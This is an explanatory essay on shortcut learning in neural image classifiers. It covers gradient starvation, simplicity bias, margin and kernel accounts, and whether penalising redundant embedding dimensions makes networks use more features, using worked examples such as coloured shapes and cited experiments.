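# Shortcut learning in classifiers, and whether penalising redundant embedding dimensions makes them use more features

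## The coloured-shapes problem and the proposed remedy

An image classifier assigns each picture to one of a fixed set of classes. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which engineers train by adjusting the network's internal weights until its answers match the labels on a set of pictures. This procedure does not determine which properties of a picture the network relies on. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) gathered cases in which networks relied on the wrong properties. Some recognised cows by the grass around them and failed on cows at a beach. Another detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did poorly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and to combine that with the hospital's pneumonia rate.

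One proposed remedy penalises the network during training whenever different parts of its internal representation of the picture carry overlapping information. The penalty is meant to free capacity for properties that the network would otherwise ignore.

### A network that reads only colour

De Plaen, Tuytelaars and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Dependence Minimization*, motivate this remedy with a small invented dataset that has three training classes: red squares, green triangles and blue triangles. A network can classify all of these correctly by colour alone. Such a network confidently classifies a red triangle, a combination absent from the training data, as a red square.

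To see why, it helps to split the network into two parts. The encoder turns the image into a list of $d$ numbers, the embedding $z$. The head, a single linear layer, turns the embedding into one score per class, $s = Wz + b$, where $W$ is a matrix of weights and $b$ a list of offsets. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one, and the training loss for an image whose correct class is $y$ is the cross-entropy:

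$$p_k = \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}, \qquad L_{\mathrm{CE}} = -\log p_y .$$

Training adjusts the encoder and head together to lower the average of this loss. The loss depends only on the probability given to the correct class, not on which properties of the image produced that probability.

Suppose the encoder outputs (1, 0, 0) for anything red, (0, 1, 0) for anything green and (0, 0, 1) for anything blue, and the head multiplies each number by a weight of 5. A red square then gets the scores (5, 0, 0), so the correct class has a probability of $e^5/(e^5+2)$, about 98.7%, and the loss is about 0.013. With a weight of 10 the loss drops below 0.0001, and larger weights bring it arbitrarily close to zero. A red triangle has the same embedding as a red square, so with a weight of 5 the network also labels it "red square" with 98.7% probability. Further training that increases the weight only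 raises the network's confidence in that answer.

Colour and shape are both discriminative features here, meaning that their values carry information about the class in the training data. Colour is also a sufficient feature, because it separates all the training classes by itself. The best rule based on shape alone gets only two thirds of a balanced training set right, because every square is red but a triangle may be green or blue. Any accurate classifier for these three classes therefore has to use colour, and the network can be faulted only for not using shape as well. This is a milder problem than in the cow example, where one would prefer a network that ignored the grass altogether.

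### When a rule counts as a shortcut

Geirhos and colleagues define shortcuts by where a decision rule works and where it fails. Many rules fail even on the training images. Others fit those images but fail on new ones from the same source. A shortcut works on both but fails when conditions change in ways the designer cares about, while some other rules keep working under those changes.

Their own demonstration uses stars and moons. In the training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. A plain three-layer network classified new images with the same layout very well, but its accuracy fell to random guessing when location no longer predicted class. It could instead have used shape, or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller than the stars. Members of the same group add in *Shortcuts*, a plain-language account in The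 Gradient, that location and shape were equally valid solutions to the training problem, so there was no reason to expect the network to prefer shape.

The behavioural definition of Geirhos and colleagues depends on a human judgement about which conditions matter. Formulas meant to replace that judgement disagree about simple cases. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) splits the input into a core and a spurious part. The spurious part must carry information about the target that the core part lacks during training, but no such information after deployment. By that standard, location is not spurious for stars and moons, because shape already determines the class. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) requires only that, within each class, the distribution of the spurious part change between training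 and test while that of the core part stays fixed, so location counts as spurious. Both definitions assume that every test image has a correct label, but a red triangle has none. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that the field still lacks a unified formal definition. The behavioural definition is therefore the usable one for the coloured shapes, provided someone states what the network ought to do with a red triangle.

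A rule that uses shape as well as colour can still get a red triangle wrong. Suppose a second rule checks shape first, and labels every square a red square, every green triangle a green triangle, and every other triangle a blue triangle. It fits the training data perfectly, as does the rule that uses only colour. But it labels a red triangle a "blue triangle", which is no more correct than the colour-only rule's answer.

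Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, call such data underspecified. They consider the set of all classifiers whose expected loss on the training distribution is at most some small number $\varepsilon$. Any two of these classifiers give nearly identical predictions on images from that distribution, so a held-out test set from the same distribution cannot be used to choose between them. In their example, the training images show cows on grass and camels on sand. One classifier uses the animal and another uses the background, and labelling one image of a cow in the desert shows which is right.

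No such label is available for the red triangle, because none of the three class names describes it. A designer who cares about shape would want the answer "triangle", while one who wants to detect unfamiliar inputs would want the network to spread its probability over several classes. De Plaen and colleagues describe "red square" as a misclassification and separately list the detection of unfamiliar inputs as future work. Detecting unfamiliar inputs seems the more natural aim in this example, because a network that registered both the redness and the triangular shape could at least be less confident in its prediction.

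The red triangle is a small case of distribution shift, a change between training and test data. Here the change is in which features occur together. Other experiments use shifts that always leave the right answer clear. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) studies robots that follow language instructions. Each task comes with its own irrelevant visual cue during training, and the cues are swapped for the test. The instruction still determines what the robot should do, so the experimenters can count how often it carries out the task associated with the cue, separately from clumsier failures.

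### Three kinds of ignored feature

A network that relies on colour may be ignoring very different kinds of feature. In the coloured-shapes training data, shape predicts the class but adds no information once the colour is known, because every red shape is a square and every green or blue shape is a triangle.

Other features are only partly discriminative. If 80% of the red squares and 30% of the triangles have dark backgrounds, for example, the background gives some evidence about the class. A network that already uses colour does not need that evidence, but the background, unlike shape, still varies among images of the same colour.

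Other attributes are label-independent, meaning they carry no information about the training label. Position in the image is one example, provided each class appears equally often in every position. Encoding position does not help a classifier predict the label, and position varies freely within every colour.

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, produced all three kinds by varying one setting. Each of their images shows one of ten shapes in one of ten textures and one of ten colours. Each shape has a partner colour, and the experimenters choose the probability that the shape appears in it. If the triangle's partner colour is red, then at a probability of 1 every triangle is red. At 0.5, half the triangles are red and the rest take other colours at random. At 0.1, shape and colour are unrelated, because there are ten colours to draw from.

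"Uses more features" could mean any of these. A network that starts to encode an object's position in the picture has added an attribute, but its embedding may still fail to distinguish a red triangle from a red square.

### The remedy and its four premises

The remedy changes the training objective. Instead of the average cross-entropy alone, training minimises

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L_{\mathrm{CE}}^{(i)} + \lambda R ,$$

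where $N$ is the number of training images, $R$ is a redundancy penalty, meaning any term that grows with statistical dependence among the dimensions of the embedding, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. De Plaen and colleagues' penalty, Adversarial Dependence Minimization (ADM for short; they write ADMin), relies on small auxiliary networks that try to predict each dimension from the others, while the encoder learns to make them fail. Zhu, Evtimova and colleagues (2023), in *Variance-Covariance Regularization Improves Representation Learning*, had earlier made much the same proposal with a covariance penalty, which measures only linear dependence between pairs of dimensions.

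De Plaen and colleagues suggest that less redundancy "could push the model to encode additional features", such as shape alongside colour, and so help it generalise better. This argument has four premises.

1. Training with cross-entropy leaves discriminative features unused.
2. The resulting embedding is redundant, in that its dimensions repeat one another's information.
3. Penalising the redundancy makes the encoder take up the unused features.
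4. Taking them up improves generalisation.

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) support the claim about cross-entropy in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*. They point out that minimising this loss maximises a bound on the information that the representation shares with the labels, and they hypothesise that this gives the network "no incentive to explain all class-dependent aspects of the input". But having no incentive to use a feature is weaker than being pushed to discard it. Whether a feature goes unused also depends on the architecture, the data and how the weights change during training.

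A classifier that relies only on colour does not necessarily have a redundant embedding either. If an embedding has several hundred dimensions that all depend on colour alone, and colour takes three values, then the dimensions must overlap heavily. But the encoder may also retain variation that the head never uses, such as traces of position or lighting, so the redundancy of a trained classifier's embedding has to be measured.

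The argument depends most on the step from penalty to new features, which also looks the least secure. A redundancy penalty measures only dependence among dimensions, so an encoder might lower it by encoding position or noise instead of the ignored feature, shape. Shape is an awkward candidate because it depends on colour throughout the training set. De Plaen and colleagues acknowledge this dependence, so for classifiers they use a looser form of their penalty that no longer applies once the dimensions are hard enough to predict from one another.

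### What "generalise" can mean

Generalisation usually means accuracy on new images of the same kind as the training images. The network that reads only colour already has perfect such accuracy on the coloured shapes, so encoding shape cannot improve it. Accuracy can improve on harder data, but Zhu and colleagues report that this family of penalties brings only modest gains on the task the network was trained for.

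They aim to improve transfer, which is performance on a new task that builds on an existing encoder. The usual procedure freezes the encoder and trains a readout, a simple classifier that takes the embedding and learns from labels for the new task. Hermann and Lampinen use a single linear layer as the readout. De Plaen and colleagues use a nearest-neighbour rule, which gives an image the most common label among the images with the closest embeddings. A readout can recover shape from a network trained on other labels if the embedding holds shape in an accessible form. This shows that the information is present, but not that the original head uses it.

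Generalisation can also mean staying correct under distribution shift, with the original head and no new labels. De Plaen and colleagues' motivating example, the red triangle, concerns this kind of generalisation. In the main test of their classifier, however, they train a network to recognise shape and then apply readouts for texture, colour and the number of objects, which tests transfer. A method that succeeds at one may not succeed at the other.

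An embedding can encode shape even when the head ignores it. Suppose the earlier embedding has a fourth number alongside the three for colour, equal to 1 for triangles and 0 for squares. The head multiplies the colour numbers by 5, as before, and the new number by 0. A linear readout trained on this embedding can identify shape without error, including for red triangles, but the head still gives a red triangle a 98.7% probability of being a red square.

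## Why cross-entropy training leans on one sufficient feature

In the coloured-shapes example, a head can fit the training data equally well whether it gives the triangle number a positive weight or a weight of 0. Gradient descent determines which of these training reaches. It repeatedly moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. These steps mostly strengthen whatever raises the correct scores quickest, and they shrink once the network classifies its examples correctly.

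### How the gradient fades

Two classes are enough to show the effect. Let the label $y$ be $+1$ or $-1$, and let a linear classifier compute a single score $w \cdot x$ whose sign is its prediction. The margin $m = y\,(w \cdot x)$ is positive when the prediction is right and grows with confidence. Cross-entropy then takes the form known as the logistic loss, and its downhill direction is simple:

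$$L = \log(1 + e^{-m}), \qquad -\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = \sigma(-m)\, y\, x, \qquad \sigma(a) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a}} .$$

The factor $\sigma(-m)$ is the probability the classifier assigns to the wrong class, and it scales each example's gradient. It is 0.5 for an untrained classifier, 0.12 at a margin of 2 and 0.0067 at a margin of 5. Only misclassified examples have a factor above 0.5. With more than two classes, the corresponding factor is one minus the probability of the correct class.

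Suppose that every input is its label times (3, 1). Each coordinate separates the classes by itself, so both features are sufficient, but the first is three times as large. Starting from zero weights, every gradient step adds a multiple of (3, 1), so the weights always have the form $c\,(3, 1)$. The first coordinate contributes $9c$ to the margin and the second contributes $c$, so the strong feature supplies 90% of the margin throughout training. The ratio is nine to one rather than three to one because the first feature is three times as large in the input and also gets three times the weight.

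At a margin of 5 the weights are (1.5, 0.5), and the gradient from each example is about 75 times smaller than at the start. If the strong feature reverses at test time, so that the input is the label times (−3, 1), the margin is −4.5 + 0.5 = −4, and the classifier gives the wrong class a probability of 98%. Further training raises this probability, because the test margin is −0.8 times the training margin and becomes more negative as the training margin grows.

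The weak feature could have classified the examples alone. Without the strong feature, its weight would have reached 5 at the same loss, ten times its actual value, and the reversal would have done no harm. Part of that difference comes from longer training, since the weak feature alone needs ten times as long to reach a margin of 5. But even after the same amount of training, with very small steps, its weight would have been about 2.6 instead of 0.5. The actual weight is lower because learning the strong feature shrinks the gradient for the weak one.

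### The 2018 account: frequent and rare features

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2018) named this effect gradient starvation. In the paper's version, the features differ in frequency instead of size. Every example of one class contains feature A, a fraction $q$ of them also contains feature B, and the other class contains neither. Feature B identifies the class wherever it appears, but it is not sufficient in the sense used here because some examples of the class lack it.

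They analysed a network with one hidden layer, under restrictive assumptions about the data and the starting weights. Suppose training stops once the network gives every example of the class a probability of at least $1-\delta$. An input that contains only feature B then gets a probability of at most

$$\sigma\!\left(q \log\frac{1-\delta}{\delta}\right).$$

If one example in ten contains B and training continues to 99.99% confidence, this bound is 72%. If half the examples contain B, the bound rises to 99%, so a moderately rare feature is barely affected. This is because, in the equations for the weights, the weight on B grows only from examples that contain B, and it grows less when the response to A is larger.

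Tachet des Combes and colleagues also made every dog picture in a cats-and-dogs dataset brighter and every cat picture darker. A standard deep network then classified altered training and test images perfectly but scored 43.2% on unaltered test images, so it had clearly come to depend on brightness. They argue that this happened because whiskers and outlines occur far less often than the brightness cue. However, they did not measure those frequencies, and brightness is also very easy to extract, so the cause of the reliance is less well established than the reliance itself.

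### Features as directions in the linearised network

Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Starvation*, defined the idea more generally. They start from an approximation for extremely wide networks, where training changes each weight so little that the scores are almost linear functions of the weights. Let $\Phi_0$ be a table with one row per training example and one column per weight. Each entry is the rate at which that example's score changes with that weight at the start of training. The scores are then $\hat y = \Phi_0\theta$, where $\theta$ is the vector of weight changes.

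Multiplying each row by its label and applying the singular value decomposition, a standard way to split a table into perpendicular directions, gives

$$Y\Phi_0 = U S V^{\top}, \qquad z = U^{\top} Y \hat y = S V^{\top}\theta .$$

Here $Y$ is the diagonal matrix of labels. The rows of $V^{\top}$ are directions in the space of weights, and Pezeshki and colleagues call these directions features. The strength of feature $j$ is the singular value $s_j$, the entry $U_{ij}$ records how much of it example $i$ contains, and $z_j$ is the network's response to it. Feature $i$ starves feature $j$ if

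$$\frac{d z_j^*}{d (s_i^2)} < 0 ,$$

where the star marks the end of training. In words, strengthening one feature leaves the network with a weaker response to the other.

For the end of training to exist, the loss must include some weight decay, a penalty $\tfrac{\kappa}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ on large weights, because otherwise the weights for separable data grow forever. The final response is then

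$$z_j^* = \frac{s_j^2}{\kappa}\sum_i U_{ij}\,\alpha_i^* ,$$

and $\alpha_i$ is the gradient factor from before, $\sigma(-m_i)$. The response to a feature is thus a sum over the examples that contain it, in which confidently classified examples count for little.

Their Theorem 2 proves starvation in a minimal case, with two classes, a linearised network and two features that overlap slightly:

$$U_{11} = U_{22} = \sqrt{1-\delta^2}, \qquad U_{21} = -U_{12} = \delta, \qquad s_1^2 > s_2^2 .$$

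Each row of $U$ stands for an example, or a block of examples, that contains mainly its own feature, and the small positive number $\delta$ is the overlap. Under these assumptions, $dz_2^*/ds_1^2$ is negative. As feature 1 gets stronger, it also helps to classify the second example, so $\alpha_2$ falls, which reduces the response to feature 2. The first example has an opposite effect, but the condition $s_1^2 > s_2^2$ ensures that this effect is smaller. The proof is first order in $\delta$, and the effect it finds is proportional to $\delta$, so features that share no examples do not suppress each other. In a numerical check with a much larger overlap, Pezeshki and colleagues held the strength of feature 2 at 2 and raised that of feature 1 from 2 to 6. The final response to feature 2 fell steadily.

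The theorem describes the solution reached at the end of training. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) points out that Pezeshki and colleagues do not explicitly show that gradients diminish during training, although the name "gradient starvation" suggests this happens.

Their definition of a feature also differs from the everyday one. In the (3, 1) example, every row of $Y\Phi_0$ is the same, so the decomposition finds only one direction and there is no second feature to starve. The two coordinates still behave as one would expect from the theory. At a margin of 5, the second weight is 2.5 if both coordinates have size 1, and 0.5 if the first has size 3. But the theorem assumes nearly separate features, so it does not cover this case. It does not strictly cover the coloured shapes either, because every image has both a colour and a shape, and the two go together.

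### The two-moons experiment

Pezeshki and colleagues illustrate starvation with a two-dimensional classification problem in which the two classes form interlocking crescents. They trained a two-layer network with 500 hidden units on two versions of the data. In the first, no straight line separates the crescents, and the network learned a curved boundary that used both the horizontal and vertical coordinates. In the second, they shifted the points slightly to open a gap of 0.1 between the classes. The network then separated the classes using only the horizontal coordinate, with a boundary that passed very close to the points.

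The gradient factor explains the difference. Without the gap, a classifier that uses only the horizontal coordinate gets some points wrong. Each of those points has a factor above 0.5 until the network also uses its vertical position. With the gap, the horizontal coordinate is sufficient, so larger weights can push every factor towards zero.

Common remedies for overfitting did not restore the curved boundary. Pezeshki and colleagues tried weight decay, dropout (which switches off random units during training), batch normalisation (which rescales the activity inside the network) and Adam, an alternative to plain gradient descent. They also tried training for longer and changing the architecture and the coordinate system. The boundaries they show are averages over ten runs with fresh data points and starting weights, so a single lucky draw does not explain the result. Their penalty on large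 scores, called spectral decoupling and examined in a later section, did produce a curved boundary.

This comparison is better evidence than the brightened dogs because the two versions of the data differ so little. The network can use the vertical coordinate, but it stops doing so when the other coordinate alone is sufficient. The training points cannot show whether it should use both, and Pezeshki and colleagues write only that the curved boundary "arguably matches the data structure better".

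### Maximum margins

Gradient starvation does not easily explain why models rely on shortcuts that sometimes fail during training. The examples on which a shortcut fails keep producing large gradients, and one would expect these to make the model learn a better feature. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, constructed a case in which this does not happen.

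Puli and colleagues trained a linear classifier on 1,000 examples with 300 coordinates each. The first coordinate was a shortcut of size 10 whose sign agreed with the label in 90% of the training examples. The second was the label itself, and the rest were random noise. The classifier could have got every example right by using only the second coordinate. Its training accuracy was 100%, but on test data in which the shortcut agreed with the label only 10% of the time, its accuracy stayed below 40% even after 50,000 passes through the training data. It had used the shortcut for most training examples and memorised the exceptions by their noise. The memorised noise didn't help on new examples where the shortcut pointed the wrong way, and accuracy on those was about 30%.

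Puli and colleagues base their explanation on a known property of gradient descent. When a linear classifier can separate the data, training with the logistic loss drives the weights towards the direction of the maximum-margin solution, which has the smallest sum of squared weights that gives every example a margin of at least 1. A coordinate of size 10 needs only a small weight to produce a large margin. With many noise coordinates, small weights are also enough to correct the few examples where the shortcut fails. Combining the shortcut with noise can therefore require a smaller sum of squared weights than using the single reliable coordinate. They prove that the maximum-margin classifier depends more on the shortcut than on the reliable feature if the shortcut is large enough and fails on fewer than a tenth of the examples. They also show that this simple dataset violates the assumption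 of slight overlap in Pezeshki and colleagues' theorem.

They infer that the remedy is to make the margins uniform. A classifier that uses the shortcut has larger margins where the shortcut is right than where it is wrong, whereas one that uses only the reliable coordinate can give all examples the same margin. If there are more examples than coordinates, it is the only classifier in their problem that can do so.

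Their account complements starvation more than it replaces it. In the (3, 1) example, the maximum-margin solution is (0.3, 0.1), which has the same nine-to-one split that gradient descent reaches from zero. But all the margins are already equal, so requiring uniform margins would change nothing. The same holds whenever the shortcut is right on every training example, as in the coloured shapes, where colour alone can give every image the same margin.

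### The kernel account

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) argue in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* that maximising margins explains only part of the preference. The neural tangent kernel (NTK) measures how much a training step on one input changes the network's score on another. In very wide networks this kernel stays fixed during training, so we can split the network's output into independent patterns over the data, the eigenfunctions of the kernel, each with an eigenvalue $\lambda_i$. Under squared error, the part of the error along pattern $i$ shrinks in proportion to $e^{-\eta\lambda_i t}$, where $t$ is training time and $\eta$ is the learning rate, so the network learns patterns with large eigenvalues first.

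Lim and colleagues worked out these patterns for linear networks on data that form clusters, with most examples in clusters that share the shortcut. The patterns that belong to the larger clusters have the larger eigenvalues, so the network learns the shortcut faster. The imbalance also remains at the end of training. If the cluster centres are perpendicular to one another, the final weight on the direction of cluster $k$ has the size

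$$|w_k| = \frac{\pi_k \lVert\mu_k\rVert}{V + \pi_k \lVert\mu_k\rVert^2},$$

where $\pi_k$ is the cluster's share of the data, $\mu_k$ its centre and $V$ the average variance within clusters. Take two clusters with 45% of the data each and two with 5% each, all with centres of length 1. If $V = 1$, the weights are 0.31 for a large cluster and 0.048 for a small one. If $V = 0.01$, they are 0.98 and 0.83. Scatter within the clusters is therefore what makes the majority feature dominate after training. Lim and colleagues saw the same thing in a small nonlinear network, whose boundary tilted towards the larger clusters only when the clusters were spread out.

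Lim and colleagues tested the margin explanation by adding a penalty on the squared score. This penalty is known as spectral decoupling, and it is one of the losses that Puli and colleagues use to even out margins. As the penalty grows without limit, the relative weights on the different patterns approach those that squared error produces. Squared error does not keep pushing margins larger, yet it still favours the majority feature on clustered data. Lim and colleagues conclude that the maximum-margin bias is "not the only major reason for shortcut learning".

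This result differs from that of Puli and colleagues, whose linear classifier escaped the shortcut once they controlled its margins, because the data differ. In Puli and colleagues' problem, one coordinate equals the label exactly, so a linear classifier can give every example the same margin, but only by using that coordinate. In Lim and colleagues' clusters, every direction is noisy, so no linear classifier can equalise the margins, and the best compromise favours the majority. Images are presumably more like Lim and colleagues' clusters, since few real properties reach a network free of noise.

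The (3, 1) example supports the wider point that losses other than the logistic loss can also make a model rely on one feature. Any loss that depends only on the margin moves the weights along (3, 1), so the strong feature supplies 90% of the margin. With squared error and a target of 1, the weights end at (0.3, 0.1), whereas training on the weak feature alone would give it a weight of 1. Pezeshki and colleagues conjecture that networks trained with squared error are more robust because they avoid starvation, but squared error does not prevent starvation in this example.

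The mathematics of the kernel account covers linear networks, and the part about learning speed assumes infinite width. Lim and colleagues studied nonlinear networks through experiments. In small convolutional networks, they found that the patterns with the largest eigenvalues responded to a patch they had placed in the corner of digit images, and to the background in photographs of birds. This association fits the theory but does not rule out the other explanations.

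### Chance at the start of training

For a given dataset and given feature sizes, these accounts predict that the network will prefer the same feature in every run. *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2020) describes a situation in which the random starting weights determine which feature it prefers.

They call their data multi-view. A car, for instance, can be recognised by its wheels or its headlights, and most pictures show both. In their simplest illustration, there are two classes, each with two features of its own. 80% of the examples contain both features of their class, 10% contain only the first and 10% only the second. A network soon learns one feature per class, which is enough to classify 90% of the examples correctly. The gradients from those examples then become negligible. The remaining 10% are too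 few to teach the network the second feature, so it memorises them by their noise. Training accuracy reaches 100%, but test accuracy stays at 90%.

Allen-Zhu and Li also describe gradient starvation, and add that a network learns whichever feature its starting weights happen to match better. They prove a version of this for a two-layer convolutional network with many classes. If a small fraction $\mu$ of the data shows only one of its class's features, a single network misclassifies about half of that fraction. The average of a modest number of networks, trained on the same data from different starting weights, misclassifies at most a hundredth of it, because between them the networks have learned all the features.

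A model with a fixed kernel cannot behave like this, because training only reweights features given in advance. Allen-Zhu and Li tested for this difference on CIFAR-100, a standard set of small photographs in 100 classes. Ten networks of one type (ResNet-34) averaged 71.7% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.4 points, but averaging their outputs gave 76.9%. The networks were about equally accurate but made different mistakes, as expected if they had learned different features. Training all ten jointly as one large network gave only 68.9%. Kernel models showed the opposite order. In one typical case on the easier CIFAR-10, joint training reached 74.7% and averaging 73.3%. The kernel account is therefore incomplete as a description of how ordinary networks acquire features, even if it correctly describes which features they learn most easily.

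Chance does not always decide which feature a network uses. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes an experiment in which Shah and colleagues (2020) joined a handwritten 0 or 1 to a photograph of a car or a truck, so that each half predicted the label perfectly. None of their networks used the photograph, and averaging several networks did not change this. If chance had decided between the halves, some of the networks would have used the photograph. Random starting weights probably matter when two features are about equally easy to learn, and stop mattering when one is much easier.

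Allen-Zhu and Li also trained a single ResNet-34 to reproduce the averaged outputs of the ten networks, a technique known as distillation, and its accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose from 71.7% to 73.7%. In their theory, the gain comes from learning the missing features, and the signal for them lies in the small scores that the averaged outputs give to the wrong class. In the two-class illustration, every image also contains a faint trace of one of the other class's two features, and the averaged networks respond to it whichever feature it is. A network that has learned only one of the two misses traces of the other, so it has to learn both to match the averaged outputs. If the theory is right, the original network had room for the missing features but lacked a training signal for them, and freeing embedding dimensions by penalising redundancy does not by itself supply that signal.

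### When ignoring a feature helps

Ignoring weak features may benefit a network. Tachet des Combes and colleagues suggest that starvation helps to explain why large networks generalise at all, since concentrating on frequent features keeps a network from fitting the peculiarities of individual examples. Pezeshki and colleagues similarly conjecture that starvation provides built-in protection against overfitting if the dominant features of the training data also predict the labels in the test data, but they do not test this separately.

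Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) provide evidence for a related claim in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*. They treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the training labels. The description's length is the number of bits needed to specify the classifier plus the number needed to correct its predictions on all $N$ examples. Suppose a simple rule takes 100 bits to specify and half a bit per example to correct, while a complex rule takes 1,000 bits to specify and needs no corrections. The simple rule gives the shorter total until $N$ reaches 1,800, and after that the complex one does. A network that behaves like this ignores a complicated feature until it has enough data that using the feature shortens the total.

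They tested the idea by training networks to tell small digits from large ones in coloured images of handwritten digits. The shape of the digit determined the label, and its colour was an easier but unreliable cue. With little data the networks relied on colour, and with more they switched to shape. In a second version, the images also contained a watermark from a large set of arbitrary patterns. The watermarks predicted the training labels better than the networks could from shape, but the relation did not carry over to new conditions. The networks relied on shape at intermediate amounts of data and switched to the watermarks with more. Across all the variants, the predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976.

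In the first version, the bias towards simple features did harm, and more data fixed it. In the second, the same bias kept the networks using the reliable feature as long as the watermarks were too hard to learn. A penalty that made an encoder learn additional predictive features sooner could help in the first case but remove that protection in the second.

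## Which feature is picked, and whether the others stay in the embedding

Gradient starvation explains why a network that already uses one feature learns little about another. It does not explain which feature the network will use, or what happens to the others inside the encoder. Researchers study the first question by building datasets in which several features predict the label, and the second by training readouts on the finished embedding.

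### Simplicity bias

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) trained four standard convolutional networks on 50,000 images, each joining a handwritten digit from MNIST to a CIFAR-10 photograph of a car or truck. They then swapped one half of each test image for the same half of another image chosen at random. Swapping the digits reduced the networks' accuracy to chance. Swapping the photographs did not change their accuracy and barely changed the distribution of their scores, so the networks were no less confident when the photograph contradicted the digit. One of the four, when trained on the photographs alone, classified 95.4% of them correctly, so it was able to learn that task.

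Shah and colleagues call this tendency simplicity bias. They defined "simple" using artificial data in which each coordinate is a feature. A coordinate's complexity is the smallest number of straight pieces that a decision boundary needs to classify as well as possible from that coordinate alone. The boundary needs one piece if all positive examples lie above zero and all negative ones below, and four if the classes alternate in five bands. A network with 2,000 hidden units, given one coordinate of the first kind and 249 of the second, used only the simple one.

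Networks can use the simple feature even when it is less reliable. In another dataset, the simple coordinate could classify at most 95% of examples correctly, while each of the others, with seven bands, could classify them all. Small networks reached about 95% accuracy on test data, and they fell to chance when Shah and colleagues shuffled the simple coordinate. The same networks reached 100% when the data lacked the simple coordinate. Tuning the learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay did not help. Training accuracy was above 98%, so the networks had presumably memorised most of the examples that the simple coordinate misclassifies, as Puli and colleagues' linear classifier did. Here simplicity bias lowers accuracy even on new data from the same distribution.

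This evidence relies on semi-synthetic datasets because the field has no general definition of a feature, as *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) points out. We can count straight pieces for a coordinate with bands, but not for fur or wheels. A digit is also far easier to recognise than a truck, so the joined images test an extreme case.

### When every cue is equally useful

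Colour is the only sufficient feature in the coloured-shapes data, which gives it an advantage over shape. Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) removed advantages of this kind in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*. They named their design WCST-ML after the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which measures how flexibly people switch between sorting rules. In the main version, each of three classes has its own colour, shape, size and orientation, so any one of these cues identifies the class perfectly during training.

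The test images contain all combinations of the cues, and Scimeca and colleagues scored the network's answers once for each cue, with that cue defining the right answer. A network that uses only colour scores 100% for colour and 33.3% for every other cue, because the other cue agrees with colour by chance in a third of the combinations.

A plain feedforward network, a small convolutional network (ResNet-20) and a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, all scored near 100% on colour after training. The feedforward network and the transformer were at chance on everything else, while ResNet-20 also picked up some size, shape and orientation, in that order. Ten runs from different starting weights gave nearly the same result, so the starting weights mattered little here. When colour no longer predicted the class, size took its place.

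When age, gender and ethnicity were equally useful cues for classifying photographs of faces, the networks relied most on ethnicity and least on age. No cue fully accounted for their answers, so they probably used something the dataset does not label. A network trained on such data may therefore come to depend on a socially sensitive attribute without anyone intending it.

To explain the order, Scimeca and colleagues estimated each cue's complexity by finding the smallest version of ResNet-20 that could memorise the labels with less than 1% error. Colour required 1,200 parameters, size 4,600 and shape 17,600, while 273,000 were not enough for orientation. The simpler a cue was by this measure, the more the networks relied on it. They argue that simple rules correspond to many more settings of the weights than complex ones, so training is more likely to end at a simple rule.

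They tested this by taking networks that used a particular cue, randomly disturbing their weights, and retraining them on the ambiguous data. Networks that had used colour returned to it even after large disturbances. Networks that had used other cues shifted towards colour as the disturbance grew, and those that had used orientation shifted soonest. Networks that had used shape withstood larger disturbances than those that had used size, the reverse of the order in the main experiment. Complexity seems to predict the positions of colour and orientation well and the order of shape and size less well, but four cues are too few to say much more.

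### Predictivity and availability

A feature can attract a network because it predicts the label well or because it is easy to extract. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, call these properties predictivity and availability, and varied them separately. They drew two hidden values for every example, $z_s$ for the shortcut and $z_c$ for the core feature, and combined them into an input with 100 coordinates:

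$$z_i \mid y \sim \mathcal{N}(y\mu_i, 1), \qquad \rho_i = \Pr(\operatorname{sign} z_i = y) = \Phi(\mu_i), \qquad x = \alpha_s z_s w_s + \alpha_c z_c w_c .$$

The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$, $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, and $w_s$ and $w_c$ are random unit vectors. Predictivity $\rho_i$ is the share of examples that the feature's sign classifies correctly. The factor $\alpha_i$ sets the feature's size in the input and therefore its availability.

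The two features are correlated, and even a statistically optimal classifier would use the shortcut to some extent. Hermann and colleagues therefore measured a network's bias as how much more closely its decisions followed the shortcut than the optimal classifier's did. When both features were 90% predictive, networks preferred the larger one. If the shortcut was large enough, they preferred it even when it was less predictive than the core feature. The bias grew with network depth and was much stronger in networks with nonlinear units than in linear ones.

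Linear models showed a weak bias on Hermann and colleagues' data because the classes overlap. The logistic loss therefore has a single best solution, in which doubling a feature's size merely halves its weight. In the (3, 1) example, many linear classifiers fit the data perfectly, and gradient descent favours those that rely on the larger feature, so the classifier drew 90% of its margin from that feature.

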